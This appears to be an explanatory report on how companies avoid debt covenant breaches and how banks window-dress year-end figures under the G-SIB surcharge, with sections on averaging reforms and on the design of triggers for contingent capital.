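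Companies also borrow less after a breach. *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) examines the covenant breaches that listed non-financial American companies reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1996 to 2005. More than a quarter of the companies reported at least one. In the year before a breach, the average company increased its net debt by 0.8% of its assets per quarter. Two quarters after the breach, it was reducing its net debt by 0.25% of assets per quarter. The decline in borrowing lasted more than two years. After allowing for differences in the companies' finances, Roberts and Sufi found that net borrowing fell by about 0.7% of assets in the quarter after a breach.

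They also read a random sample of the filings, in which one company in three stated that its lender had reduced the credit available, raised the interest rate or demanded more collateral. Yet only 4% left their lenders within two quarters, probably because no other lender offered better terms.

Some of the cuts companies make after a breach may be good for the business. Ersahin, Irani and Le (2019) found in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* that companies cut jobs and investment and closed sites mainly in their less productive or non-core operations. Shareholders still tend to take a breach as bad news. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) found that share prices fell by an average of 3.9% over the three days around a report that showed a breach.

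### The search for missing breaches

If companies work to avoid these costs, narrow breaches should be unusually rare. *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) tested this with a large database of commercial loans. It found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires". As a result, many borrowers operate near the limit, and breaches often happen without financial distress.

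The test starts by measuring each borrower's slack in each quarter and sorting the results into narrow bins of equal width. If nobody is steering around the line, the number of cases should change gradually from bin to bin, and each bin should hold roughly the average of its two neighbours:

$$\hat{n}_i = \frac{n_{i-1}+n_{i+1}}{2}$$

n̂ᵢ is the expected number of cases in bin i, and the other two terms are the actual numbers in the bins on either side. If borrowers manage their accounts to avoid breaches, there should be fewer cases than expected in the bin just past the covenant limit and more than expected in the bin just within it.

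Dichev and Skinner focused on current ratio and net worth covenants, which are common and use fairly standard accounting measures, and found clear evidence that borrowers avoid violating them. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study and got consistent results, though these were sensitive to bin width. When they extended the data to 2000–2019, they again found avoidance overall, but none for debt-to-EBITDA, the most common financial covenant.

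Bordeman and Demerjian suggest that covenants differ in how much reason and ability they give borrowers to avoid a breach. This is plausible, because a company can improve its current ratio on a particular day by delaying a purchase, whereas EBITDA in a covenant usually covers a whole year. But poor data could also explain the missing pattern. Definitions of debt and EBITDA vary between contracts, and researchers who rely on databases apply one standard definition of each to all of them.

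*Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* tests this explanation with ratios and limits that companies themselves published between 2000 and 2016. The database estimates turn out to exaggerate breaches enormously:

| Covenant | Avoidance found in database estimates? | Cases in breach, database estimates | Cases in breach, companies' own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ratio | Yes | 54.8% | 4.8% |
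| Net worth | Yes | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Debt-to-EBITDA | No | 22.6% | 0.7% |

With so many false breaches in the data, a real gap at the line could easily disappear. The next table applies the bunching test to the same 7,480 debt-to-EBITDA cases in three ways, with bins about 3% of the limit wide:

| Data used | Just on the wrong side: actual (expected) | Just on the safe side: actual (expected) |
|---|---|---|
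| Database ratios and limits | 118 (109) | 97 (139) |
| Database ratios, companies' own limits | 140 (138.5) | 155 (177) |
| Companies' own ratios and limits | 1 (38.5) | 73 (48.5) |

The gap appears only in the bottom row. Correcting the limits alone doesn't reveal it, so the main problem is how the databases measure debt and EBITDA. Since the companies and quarters are the same in every row, measurement error explains the exception better than any special feature of the covenant. The current ratio and net worth estimates are also unreliable, since roughly nine in ten of the breaches they show are false. But random error usually blurs a gap instead of creating one, so Dichev and Skinner's result may understate the real pattern.

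The companies that publish their exact ratios make up about a tenth of the original sample, and they are larger and more indebted than the rest. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* finds little sign that companies stop publishing when a breach is near, which would create a false gap. The share of companies publishing their ratios stayed steady in the two years around a breach, and the few that stopped reporting on their covenants altogether were no more likely to disclose a breach in the following year.

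### A gap without a pile

The expected values also give the counts for the two bins missing from the table. From the wrong side of the line to the safe side, the four bins held 4, 1, 73 and 96 cases. The count rises sharply at the line, but cases do not pile up just on the safe side. The first bin on the safe side looks too full only because the bin across the line is almost empty.

The pattern is the same in wider bins. When the study combined debt-to-EBITDA with current ratio and net worth covenants, 39% of cases were inside the limit by 25% to 50%, and 30% were inside it by less than 25%. Only 0.6% had missed it by up to 25%. This fits better with companies keeping a margin than with most at-risk companies narrowly avoiding a breach at the last minute, which should produce a cluster of cases just inside the limit. The figures don't show how companies keep that margin.

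Lenders evidently relax some covenants before the borrower breaches them. In a sample of 12,892 cases, companies breached 93 times under the limits then in force, but they would have breached 189 times under the previous quarter's limits. For debt-to-EBITDA, the numbers were 27 and 85. Some of these changes in limits may have been in the contract from the start. Even 189 breaches would be far too few to fill the gap.

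The gap makes Chava and Roberts's estimate of how a breach affects investment less reliable. Their regression discontinuity design assumes that companies cannot choose which side of the limit they land on. If most companies in danger of a breach manage to avoid it, those that do breach may be unusually weak or badly run, and may have been about to cut investment anyway. Using the companies' own figures, *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* finds that quarterly investment was lower by 0.7% of capital after a breach in the full sample, but no different among companies within 50% of the limit. That smaller sample had few breaches, so the paper could have missed a real effect near the limit. Roberts and Sufi's reading of the filings is firmer evidence that breaches have consequences, because it records what lenders did.

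### Three ways to stay within the limit

The quickest method is to change an accounting estimate. Suppose a company's customers owe it $20 million, and it expects 5% of that to go unpaid. It records a cost of $1 million. If it lowers the estimate to 2%, the cost falls to $400,000 and EBITDA normally rises by $600,000, even though customers have paid no more. Entries like this, which make profit differ from cash flow, are called accruals. DeFond and Jiambalvo (1994), in *Debt Covenant Violation and Manipulation of Accruals*, examined 94 companies that had reported breaches and found unusually high accruals in the year before. Every company in the sample went on to breach, so the study could not count the attempts that succeeded.

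In *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management*, Franz, HassabElnaby and Lobo (2014) found that companies close to breaching a covenant, and those already in breach, adjusted their earnings more than companies far from a breach. The effect appeared mainly in companies with poor credit ratings and those that missed analysts' forecasts.

Companies can also change their operations, such as by cutting advertising or research, or by producing more than they can sell. A factory with fixed costs of $10 million that makes and sells 100,000 units assigns $100 of those costs to each unit. If it makes 125,000 units and still sells 100,000, it assigns only $80 to each. The recorded cost of the units it sold falls by $2 million, and profit rises by the same amount. The other $2 million of fixed costs is counted in the value of its inventory, and the company has spent money making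 25,000 unsold units.

Franz and colleagues found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts, companies with stronger reasons to avoid a breach shifted towards these real methods and adjusted their earnings more overall. The stricter rules may therefore have pushed companies towards methods that do more damage. *Earnings Management to Avoid Debt Covenant Violations and Future Performance* (Dyreng, Hillegeist and Penalva, 2022) compared companies that breached with others at similar risk that did not. On average, shareholders did better when a company avoided a breach by adjusting accruals than when it breached without adjusting its earnings. They did worse when a company used real methods but still breached.

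A third method is to negotiate how the loan contract defines EBITDA. The contract can let the borrower leave out certain costs, known as add-backs. In December 2008 the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday reported a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.22 against a limit of 4.5. A standard calculation from database figures gives 5.96. Its contract added back rent, share-based pay, bad debts and up to $10 million of the cost of closing restaurants, among other things. Its lenders had also raised the limit from 3.25 earlier that year. Ruby Tuesday would have been in breach under either the old limit or the standard calculation. Because the contract added back bad debts, however, the company could not have improved the ratio by lowering its estimate of unpaid bills.

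Definitions also matter for simpler measures, such as the current ratio. At the end of 2007, the oil and gas company Chaparral Energy had a current ratio of 0.69 under normal accounting rules, and its covenant required at least 1.0. Under its contract, unused credit counted as a current asset, which brought the ratio to 1.49. *Contractual Complexity in Debt Agreements* (Badawi, Dyreng, de Fontenay and Hills, 2022) shows that the definition of a covenant like debt-to-EBITDA varies widely between contracts.

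This is harder to call manipulation, because the lender agreed to the terms. Leaving out the one-off cost of closing a restaurant may give a fairer picture of whether the borrower can repay. But a generous definition can also keep a weak borrower out of breach without any false entry in its accounts, and an outsider comparing published profits with the limit would not know why the borrower was not in breach.

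### What happens when lenders don't enforce

A borrower has less reason to avoid a breach if its lender is likely to ignore it. Bird and colleagues compared estimated breaches from 1996 to 2008 with the breaches that companies disclosed as material, and treated disclosure as a sign that the lender had enforced the covenant. By this measure, lenders enforced only 11% of breaches. The rate varied between 5% and 18% over time and was highest when credit was scarce. Lenders were more lenient with borrowers who could easily raise money elsewhere and more likely to act if a company breached several covenants at once.

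These estimates suffer from measurement error, as the earlier bunching tests did. Bird and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the existence of leniency than on its exact extent. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* repeats the analysis and first gets a similar rate of about 9%. When it reclassifies the apparent breaches of companies that had stated they were in compliance, the rate rises to 94%, because most of the breaches that lenders seemed to ignore had never happened.

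The 94% figure shows that companies disclose nearly all real breaches, but not how often lenders punish them. Roberts and Sufi's one-in-three figure is a better guide to how often lenders impose tougher terms, though some companies may not have reported them.

The difference between these rates can determine whether it is worthwhile for a manager to avoid a breach. Suppose tougher terms would cost a company $2 million, and avoiding the breach would cost $500,000. If the chance of tougher terms is 11%, the expected cost of a breach is $220,000, so avoiding it isn't worthwhile. A one-in-three chance raises the expected cost to about $667,000, which is more than the cost of avoiding the breach. Leniency therefore weakens the incentive without removing it, and even a waived breach may involve a fee and a fall in the share price.

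Managers have other reasons to avoid a breach. Adler (2021), in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*, quotes Dichev and Skinner's point that any outside review takes up managers' time and forces them to justify their plans. In Adler's model, companies cannot tell in advance how the bank will react, and this uncertainty alone makes them borrow and invest less as they approach the limit.

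### Manipulation or good management?

A company can avoid a breach by delaying spending rather than adjusting its accounts. The electronics manufacturer Vishay told investors in its 2010 annual report that it could defer capital expenditure and other discretionary spending to stay within its covenants. A lender worried about repayment might welcome such delays.

This sort of caution is widespread. For the median listed American company, Adler estimates that a 25% fall in earnings leads to 15% less investment simply because it brings the covenant limit closer. The effect was stronger for companies with no credit rating or no established relationship with their lenders, which could expect harsher treatment after a breach. It was weaker for companies that looked likely to manipulate their accounts, as one would expect if manipulation is a substitute for caution. In *Anticipating binding constraints*,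 Teoh (2022) analysed what companies said on calls with investors. Companies that expressed concern about future breaches cut their investment, borrowing and payments to shareholders.

Adler's model gives a strong reason not to treat bunching as proof of manipulation. Companies in the model respond to a covenant by changing how much they borrow and invest, yet they bunch at the limit much as real companies do. Bunching shows that companies are avoiding breaches, but it takes separate evidence, such as the unusual accruals that DeFond and Jiambalvo found, to show that they do so by manipulating their accounts.

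Bourveau, Stice and Wang (2019), in *Strategic Disclosure and Debt Covenant Violation*, found that managers' forecasts had become more optimistic before their companies breached a covenant, in a way that honest error did not explain. The more optimistic managers also took more risk and paid out more in dividends, which left less money for the lender. Teoh found the opposite behavior among companies that discussed their concerns openly.

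Manipulation can be hard to distinguish from good management even when the facts are known. Cutting advertising is real earnings management if the purpose is to inflate this year's profit, but prudent if the company can no longer afford the campaign. A lender cares more about whether the company is now better able to repay. Suppose the company that owes $40 million has EBITDA of $9.8 million, which puts its ratio at 4.08, just over the limit of four. It could postpone buying a $1 million machine and use the money to repay debt, or it could lower its estimate of unpaid bills, which would add $250,000 to EBITDA. Either would bring the reported ratio down to 3.98, but only the repayment would reduce what the company owes.

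## What do banks do when a rule measures them on a known date?

Shortly before the date, many banks shrink the activities the rule counts, then let them grow back. Unlike covenants based on a year's earnings, many bank rules use the balance sheet on the last day of a quarter or year, and a large bank can change parts of it within days. The most detailed evidence comes from a surcharge on the world's largest banks, because some of them have much more to gain than others from looking smaller in December.

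### The surcharge on the largest banks

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. Regulators require capital to be at least a set percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system, need extra capital. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed this surcharge, and regulators phased it in from 2016 to 2019.

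Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, explain how it works. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial companies, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. Each category counts for 20% of the bank's score, which is

$$S = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i w_i \,\frac{x_i}{X_i}$$

where xᵢ is the bank's amount of indicator i, Xᵢ is the total for a sample of about 75 of the largest banks, and wᵢ is the indicator's weight. A bank with 2% of the total for every indicator scores 200 points. The score puts the bank in a bucket, and the bucket sets the surcharge:

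| Score | Surcharge (share of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The capital requirement jumps at every line. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs €10 billion of extra capital at 229 points and €15 billion at 230. At the 130 and 530 lines, a single point raises the requirement by €10 billion. Most of the indicators use amounts on the last day of the bank's financial year, a date the bank knows well in advance.

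### The December dip

Naylor and colleagues focused on over-the-counter derivatives, contracts such as interest rate swaps that two parties agree directly with each other. The surcharge depends partly on their notional amount, the sum on which the payments are calculated. If two banks swap fixed for floating interest on €100 million, the notional amount is €100 million, though they exchange only the interest. This indicator has a weight of only 6.67% in the score.

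The data cover 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022, and these banks held 97% of the world's derivatives by notional amount. For each bank and year, the study compares the fourth quarter with the quarters on either side:

$$W = \frac{(Q_3 - Q_4) + (Q_1 - Q_4)}{0.5\,(Q_3 + Q_1)} \times 100$$

After 2016, the average was 9%. It was 14% for banks that trade heavily, and 18% for the heavy traders that the surcharge constrained. (Some banks face a higher national surcharge, so a lower global score gains them nothing.) Among the 10 constrained trading banks that were typically just below a line, the average was 22%.

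These averages could reflect other differences between the banks, so the study also used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed after a rule took effect. One group was the 15 banks that were below a line by 40 points or less in at least half the years. The other was the remaining 55, which were above a line or far from one. Before 2016, both groups had a year-end dip of about 5%. The first group's dip then grew to more than 20% in 2019, while the second group's hardly changed.

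After allowing for the banks' size, business model, capital and country, the extra dip was 8 percentage points. The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives, so Naylor and colleagues conclude that the surcharge reduces year-end derivatives by around €30 trillion, about 5% of the world total. That is roughly half the whole year-end contraction. Other banks do not seem to have picked up the business, because their own dip would have shrunk if they had.

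The euro figure may be too high, because the formula as printed gives twice the percentage fall. A bank with derivatives of 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March gets a value of 20%, though its December figure is only 10% lower. If the study used the formula as printed, an extra 8 points means a fall of 4%, or about €14 trillion. Two of the study's alternative measures don't have this problem. One compares December with September and gives 6 points, or €21 trillion. The other compares December with the average of the previous three quarters and gives 8 points, or €28 trillion. The estimate that the surcharge explains half the contraction is safer, because any doubling would affect both sides of the comparison.

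### How firm is the result?

The result depends on which banks count as near a line:

| Banks counted as near a line | Extra year-end dip (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From 30 points below to the line | 12 |
| From 40 points below to the line | 8 |
| From 25 below to 5 above | 8 |
| Within 25 either side | 4 |
| From 20 below to 15 above | 0 |

The last two estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Naylor and colleagues' explanation is that supervisors can use their judgement to move a bank up a bucket, so a bank just above a line may expect to be put back if it dips below. Only the banks just below would then have a strong reason to shrink. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the range after seeing in a scatterplot that the sharpest dips were just below the lines, so the result is less convincing than if they had chosen it beforehand.

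The yearly estimates are significant for 2017 to 2019 but not for 2020 or 2021, when the gap was around 5 points. By the end of 2021, only seven banks were just below a line, compared with 13 to 16 in the first four years. The group near the line therefore included many banks with little to gain.

The banking industry rejects the study's conclusion. GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response*, from three trade associations whose members would have to pay for new reporting, argues that the evidence is not robust. The associations say that clients trade less in December anyway, and that banks regularly take part in compression, in which they cancel overlapping contracts with one another while keeping their risks about the same. The associations add that the model explains only about 13% of the variation in derivatives (its adjusted R² is 0.13).

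Comparing the two groups partly answers this, because a seasonal slowdown or a round of compression that affected all banks equally could not explain why only one group's dip grew after 2016. A low R² means that many other things also move a bank's year-end figures, but the estimate of this effect can still be right.

A more serious possibility is that the two groups changed for different reasons. The banks near a line held an average of €19.4 trillion in derivatives, compared with €4.4 trillion for the others. If big dealers began compressing more contracts each December after 2016, the result would look similar. The study partly addresses this by allowing for a separate change among trading banks after 2016. Among banks with more than €800 billion in assets, the extra dip is 11 points. Compression also cancels contracts permanently, whereas derivatives at euro area and American banks fall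 in December and recover by March. This evidence doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because even among the largest banks, those near a line held nearly twice as many derivatives as the rest.

The associations also argue that banks can barely window-dress, because a bank would have to cut €916 billion of derivatives to lower its score by one point. That is less than 5% of what the average bank near a line holds. A bank of that size heading for 231 points could get below 230 by cutting its derivatives by a tenth for the day. It might need to cut less, since the associations complain that derivatives enter the score through four categories. Their argument is stronger for a bank 20 points over a line, which could not get under it by cutting derivatives alone.

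### Repos and the leverage ratio

Banks can also quickly cut repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds. Many repos last only a day, so a bank can shrink its balance sheet by not renewing them. Naylor and colleagues' result for repos is weaker. After 2016, banks near a line increased their year-end cuts by 13 percentage points more than other banks did, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. In the raw data, banks away from the lines cut their repos more.

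Naylor and colleagues suggest that quarterly data are too coarse for such short loans, and describe a 2023 study by Bassi and colleagues that used daily transactions. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets but maintained the others. G-SIBs further from a threshold maintained both kinds. This is the pattern we would expect from window dressing, but each group had only three banks.

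Better evidence on repos comes from a different rule, the leverage ratio. It divides a bank's capital by its total exposures, however safe they are. A bank with €40 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4%. If it lets €50 billion of repos expire on the last day of the quarter, its ratio rises to 4.2%, and it can lend the money again the next day.

Countries applied the rule differently, which created a natural experiment. Banks in the European Union could calculate the ratio from their quarter-end positions, while some other countries made banks average their daily positions. Naylor and colleagues report that Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren found in 2022 that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere, enough to affect prices. Since the quarter ended on the same day for everyone, the calendar alone can't explain the difference.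 Other differences between the countries' banks might explain some of it.

Bassi and colleagues estimate that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5% in the last few days of a quarter and by 25% at the end of the year. In 2018 the Basel Committee called this kind of window dressing "unacceptable", and in 2019 it told banks to publish daily averages for repos and similar loans alongside the quarter-end figures.

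### Banks in the wrong bucket

A December dip matters to a regulator only if it changes the capital a bank must hold. Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik tested whether it did for EU banks by estimating the banks' scores at the neighbouring quarter-ends. According to Naylor and colleagues, the study found that up to 13 banks had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 than those scores implied, and that three of them avoided being classed as G-SIBs. The true number could be higher, because banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, which would lower the scores used for comparison.

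One bank's window dressing also raises other banks' scores, because each score depends on shares of a total. Suppose two banks each hold 10 units of an indicator out of 100. If one cuts its holding to 5 on the measurement date, the total falls to 95, and the other bank's share rises from 10% to 10.5% even though its holding hasn't changed. Banks that mainly trade can shrink for a day more easily than banks that mainly lend to households, so the rule treats the household lenders too harshly.

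### Why averaging works

Suppose a balance is 1,200 for 29 days and 400 on the thirtieth. A rule that looks only at the thirtieth day records 400. The average over the month is

$$\frac{29 \times 1{,}200 + 400}{30} \approx 1{,}173$$

so the dip lowers the recorded figure by 27 instead of 800. More generally, a dip of size D that lasts k days out of N lowers the average by kD/N. The only way to get the average down to 400 is to hold 400 all month, or to go even lower for part of it. A bank can still reduce its score under such a rule, but only by being smaller for much of the period, which is what the regulator wants anyway.

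The average has to include enough days. The next table uses the same one-day dip from 1,200 to 400, in a year of twelve 30-day months:

| What the rule records | Dip at year-end only | Dip at every quarter-end | Dip at every month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Average of month-ends | 1,133 | 933 | 400 |
| Average of all days | 1,198 | 1,191 | 1,173 |

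If a rule averages measurements from a few known dates, a bank can prepare for each date. EU banks already cut their repos at the end of every quarter. Daily averaging is the only version in the table that works against all three patterns.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. It asked for views on daily, month-end and quarter-end averaging, but saw benefits in making daily averages the default. Banks would still report once a year, submitting the average rather than every daily figure. The committee warned that if some indicators used less frequent averages than others, banks might shift their window dressing to those indicators.

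The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, would leave some of that risk in place to save work. American G-SIBs would report daily averages for derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and their assets and liabilities with other financial companies. These are relatively easy to change for a day, and the banks already track much of the data daily. The banks would report monthly averages for five other indicators, including Level 3 assets and securities outstanding. Level 3 assets have no observable market price and are hard to sell quickly, and much of the value of securities outstanding depends on the bank's share price.

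Large banks that are not G-SIBs would average only their four quarter-end values. The Federal Reserve Board argues that they have less reason to manage the figures. Most of them do, but a bank just under 130 points has a great deal to lose by crossing that threshold, and with quarter-end averages it would need to manage its figures on only four days a year. One of the Basel Committee's options would address this by requiring more frequent averaging from any bank close to 130 points.

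### What averaging costs

GFMA, IIF and ISDA say banks currently fill in the surcharge forms through a quarterly process, with checks to reconcile the figures. To produce daily or even monthly averages, a group with subsidiaries in many countries would have to rebuild its systems. Until then, it might use estimates, which could make the data less reliable. Cross-border claims are especially difficult because staff may have to work out by hand where each guarantor or piece of collateral is located.

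The associations prefer averages of quarter-end figures, partly because Naylor and colleagues detected window dressing with quarterly data. But although quarterly data can reveal a dip at year-end, averaging quarter-end figures would not stop banks from lowering them every quarter. The associations have a stronger case against extending daily averaging to all the indicators, since the study examined only derivatives and repos.

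An average also takes longer to reflect a real change. Suppose a tripwire is set to trip when the balance falls below 500, and the balance drops from 1,200 to 400 and stays there. A rule that checks the balance each day trips immediately. A rule that uses the average of the last 30 days trips on the twenty-seventh day, when the average reaches 480. The same delay applies to growth. If a merger doubles a bank's activity halfway through the year, the annual average rises only 50%. The Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on how to handle such cases.

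### Smaller steps

The other remedy is to attach smaller consequences to crossing each threshold. American G-SIBs calculate a second score, method 2, and the higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. Method 2 multiplies most indicators by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a world total, which makes the score easier to predict but also easier to target. Under the Basel formula, a bank can't be sure of its score until other banks have reported, and banks that window-dress heavily seem to leave a margin below the threshold. The Federal Reserve Board has observed that method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the thresholds, especially at year-end.

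Its proposal would narrow the bands in method 2 from 100 points to 20, and the surcharge would change by 0.1 percentage points between bands instead of 0.5. A bank scoring 229 points would have a surcharge of 1.2% instead of 1.0%, and a bank scoring 230 would have one of 1.3% instead of 1.5%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving from 229 to 230 would require $1 billion of extra capital instead of $5 billion. The bands for the original score would stay the same to match other countries, so a bank whose surcharge depends on that score would still face the larger jumps.

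Banks can still gain from shrinking for a day when the steps are smaller. Suppose that banks with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can each take 10 points off their year-end score, and that their scores are spread evenly. With 100-point bands, one bank in ten drops into a lower band and needs $5 billion less capital. With 20-point bands, half of them do, and each needs $1 billion less. The average saving is $500 million in both cases. Because smaller steps only spread the saving across more banks, the rule also needs to average scores over time.

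### Where the reforms stand

The Basel Committee planned to start using averages in January 2027, after a transition year in which banks would report both kinds of figure. The trade associations asked it to wait until one to two years after the main banking jurisdictions had put the wider Basel III capital rules into effect. It is unclear whether the committee has adopted its plan. In March 2026, when the transition year should already have begun, the Federal Reserve Board still referred to the plan as a consultation.

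Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to finalise the surcharge framework and the Basel III rules shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). She gave no date, but *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reported that the board would vote on both on 10 December.

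## Should a trigger rest on accounts, market prices or a supervisor's judgement?

Each of the three has a weakness. Accounts often show trouble only after a bank has lost its money or its depositors. A share price reacts sooner, but it moves with what traders expect the trigger to do, so the trigger can distort the price it relies on. A supervisor can consider everything, but may hesitate, and the people who lose money can challenge the decision in court. The best evidence comes from contingent capital, because economists, banks and regulators have argued since 2005 about what should trigger it.

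### Debt that turns into capital

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion, ordinary debts of $90 billion and contingent debt of $4 billion, leaving $6 billion of capital. A $3 billion loss cuts its capital to $3 billion. If the contingent debt then converts into shares, the bank no longer owes the $4 billion, and its capital rises to $7 billion. A further $5 billion loss would leave it with $2 billion of capital, whereas without the conversion it would be insolvent. Prescott (2011) points out in *Contingent Capital* that conversion provides no new cash beyond the interest the bank saves.

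The economist Mark Flannery proposed this kind of debt in 2005. A weak bank finds it hard to sell new shares, because part of the buyers' money would protect its existing lenders. With contingent debt, investors commit their money before the trouble starts. The bank also gets a chance to reorganise before bankruptcy, which many people thought would have made the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 less disruptive.

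An automatic trigger takes the decision away from people who have reasons to delay it. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) notes that managers may wait for a recovery or a bailout, especially if conversion would punish shareholders. Regulators may delay because of political pressure or fear of a false alarm.

Flannery wanted the debt to convert when the market value of the bank's shares fell to a set level. Banks based their triggers on their accounts instead. Lloyds issued the first such bond in November 2009, with a trigger at 5% of risk-weighted assets, and Rabobank followed in March 2010 with a 7% trigger. Credit Suisse's bond of February 2011 would convert at 7% or whenever the Swiss regulator decided. By September 2015 banks had raised more than $360 billion from over 300 issues. According to *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles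 with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015), none of them had a market trigger.

### The case for share prices

Many academics thought the banks had chosen badly. A share price can reflect bad news within minutes, while a bank publishes its accounts a few times a year. Prices also combine what many traders know. Prescott cites a 1984 study in which the price of orange juice futures predicted changes in Florida's weather better than the National Weather Service did.

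Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared large banks that failed or needed public help after Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008 with large banks that did not. Pennacchi and Tchistyi report that the two groups had almost the same average regulatory capital ratio beforehand, and that the troubled group's average was higher shortly before Lehman failed. When Haldane used the market value of the banks' shares instead, the troubled group had fallen far below the other well before Lehman's failure. These are group averages, so they don't show how many sound banks would have set off a price trigger.

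The trigger would have to use the price of the bank's ordinary shares. Sundaresan and Wang explain that contingent debt protects higher-ranking lenders by absorbing losses first. The price of those lenders' bonds may therefore barely fall while the bank weakens. If it does fall sharply, traders must think that converting the contingent debt won't be enough, and by then it is probably too late. Shareholders take losses before any lender, so the share price should drop soonest.

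### A price that depends on its own trigger

The difficulty is that conversion changes what a share is worth, so traders have to predict it before they can price the share. Prescott shows the problem with a very simple bank. It has one share and a debt of 1, and everyone knows what the whole bank is worth, a value called θ. If the share price is 1.5 or less, the debt converts into α new shares. The price of a share is then

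$$p = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\theta}{1+\alpha} & \text{if the debt converts} \\[2ex] \theta - 1 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a bank worth 2.8 has one share and a debt of 1, which converts into one new share if the share price is below 1.5. If traders expect conversion, they divide 2.8 between two shares and pay 1.4 for each, so the debt converts. If they expect no conversion, they subtract the debt from 2.8 and pay 1.8, so it doesn't convert. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and nothing about the bank determines which one traders will hold.

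Now suppose the debt converts into only half a share and the bank is worth 2.4. If traders expect conversion, a share is worth 2.4 divided by 1.5, or 1.6, which is too high to trip the trigger. If they expect no conversion, it is worth 1.4, which trips it. Both expectations defeat themselves, so no price is consistent with the rule. The following table applies the same test to other values:

| Value of the bank | Share price without conversion | Price after converting into one share | Outcome | Price after converting into half a share | Outcome |
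|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | Converts | 1.40 | Converts |
| 2.4 | 1.40 | 1.20 | Converts | 1.60 | No consistent price |
| 2.8 | 1.80 | 1.40 | Either | 1.87 | Does not convert |
| 3.2 | 2.20 | 1.60 | Does not convert | 2.13 | Does not convert |

With one new share, either outcome is possible when the bank is worth more than 2.5 and no more than 3. With half a new share, no price is consistent when the bank is worth more than 2.25 and no more than 2.5.

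Sundaresan and Wang warn that having two possible prices could also lead to attempts at market manipulation. At a value of 2.8, conversion gives the lender a share worth 1.4 in place of a debt worth 1, and costs the original shareholder 0.4. The lender therefore gains by driving the price below 1.5, and the shareholder gains by holding it up.

They also give the general condition for avoiding the problem. Let A be the value of the bank's assets, B its ordinary debt, C its contingent debt, K the trigger price and m the number of new shares, with one share to begin with. At the date when the debt falls due, the two outcomes are consistent with the rule when

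$$\text{no conversion: } A > B + K + C \qquad\qquad \text{conversion: } A \le B + K + mK$$

The two ranges meet exactly only when mK = C, that is, when the new shares, valued at the trigger price, are worth the same as the debt they replace. In Prescott's example, that requires two-thirds of a share. If mK is larger than C, the ranges overlap and some banks have two possible prices. If mK is smaller, the ranges leave a gap and some banks have no possible price.

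In the published version, Sundaresan and Wang's *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015), this became a requirement that traders expect no transfer of value at conversion. The requirement would be hard to meet in practice, because the right number of shares depends on the debt's market value at the time. It also rules out punishing shareholders for the risks their bank took. If the debt in Prescott's example converts into two-thirds of a share, the original shareholder even benefits from conversion in a bad year. When the bank is worth 2, the original share is worth 1.20 with conversion and 1.00 without.

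Prescott doubts that punishing poor results matters so much. In earlier work, he and David Marshall found that the most effective way to discourage a bank from taking excessive risks was to reduce its shareholders' gains when it did extremely well. This worked because very high returns were more likely to come from excessive risk than from a sensible amount. The same reasoning would favour a ceiling on an agent's balance, but only if very high profits were more common among agents that cheat than among honest ones.

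### Repairing the price trigger

Prescott considers several repairs. One is to ban trades on an exchange at prices above 1.25 and up to 1.5. A bank worth 2.8 would then have only one possible price, 1.8, because 1.4 would be illegal. But the regulator would need to know in advance how far conversion would move the price, which changes with the state of the economy.

The trigger could instead depend on the total value of the bank's shares and debt, which conversion leaves unchanged in the example. But bank debt trades much less often than shares, so its price is less reliable. And if conversion rescues the bank from a crisis, as supporters of conversion hope, it changes the total value, and the trigger is circular again.

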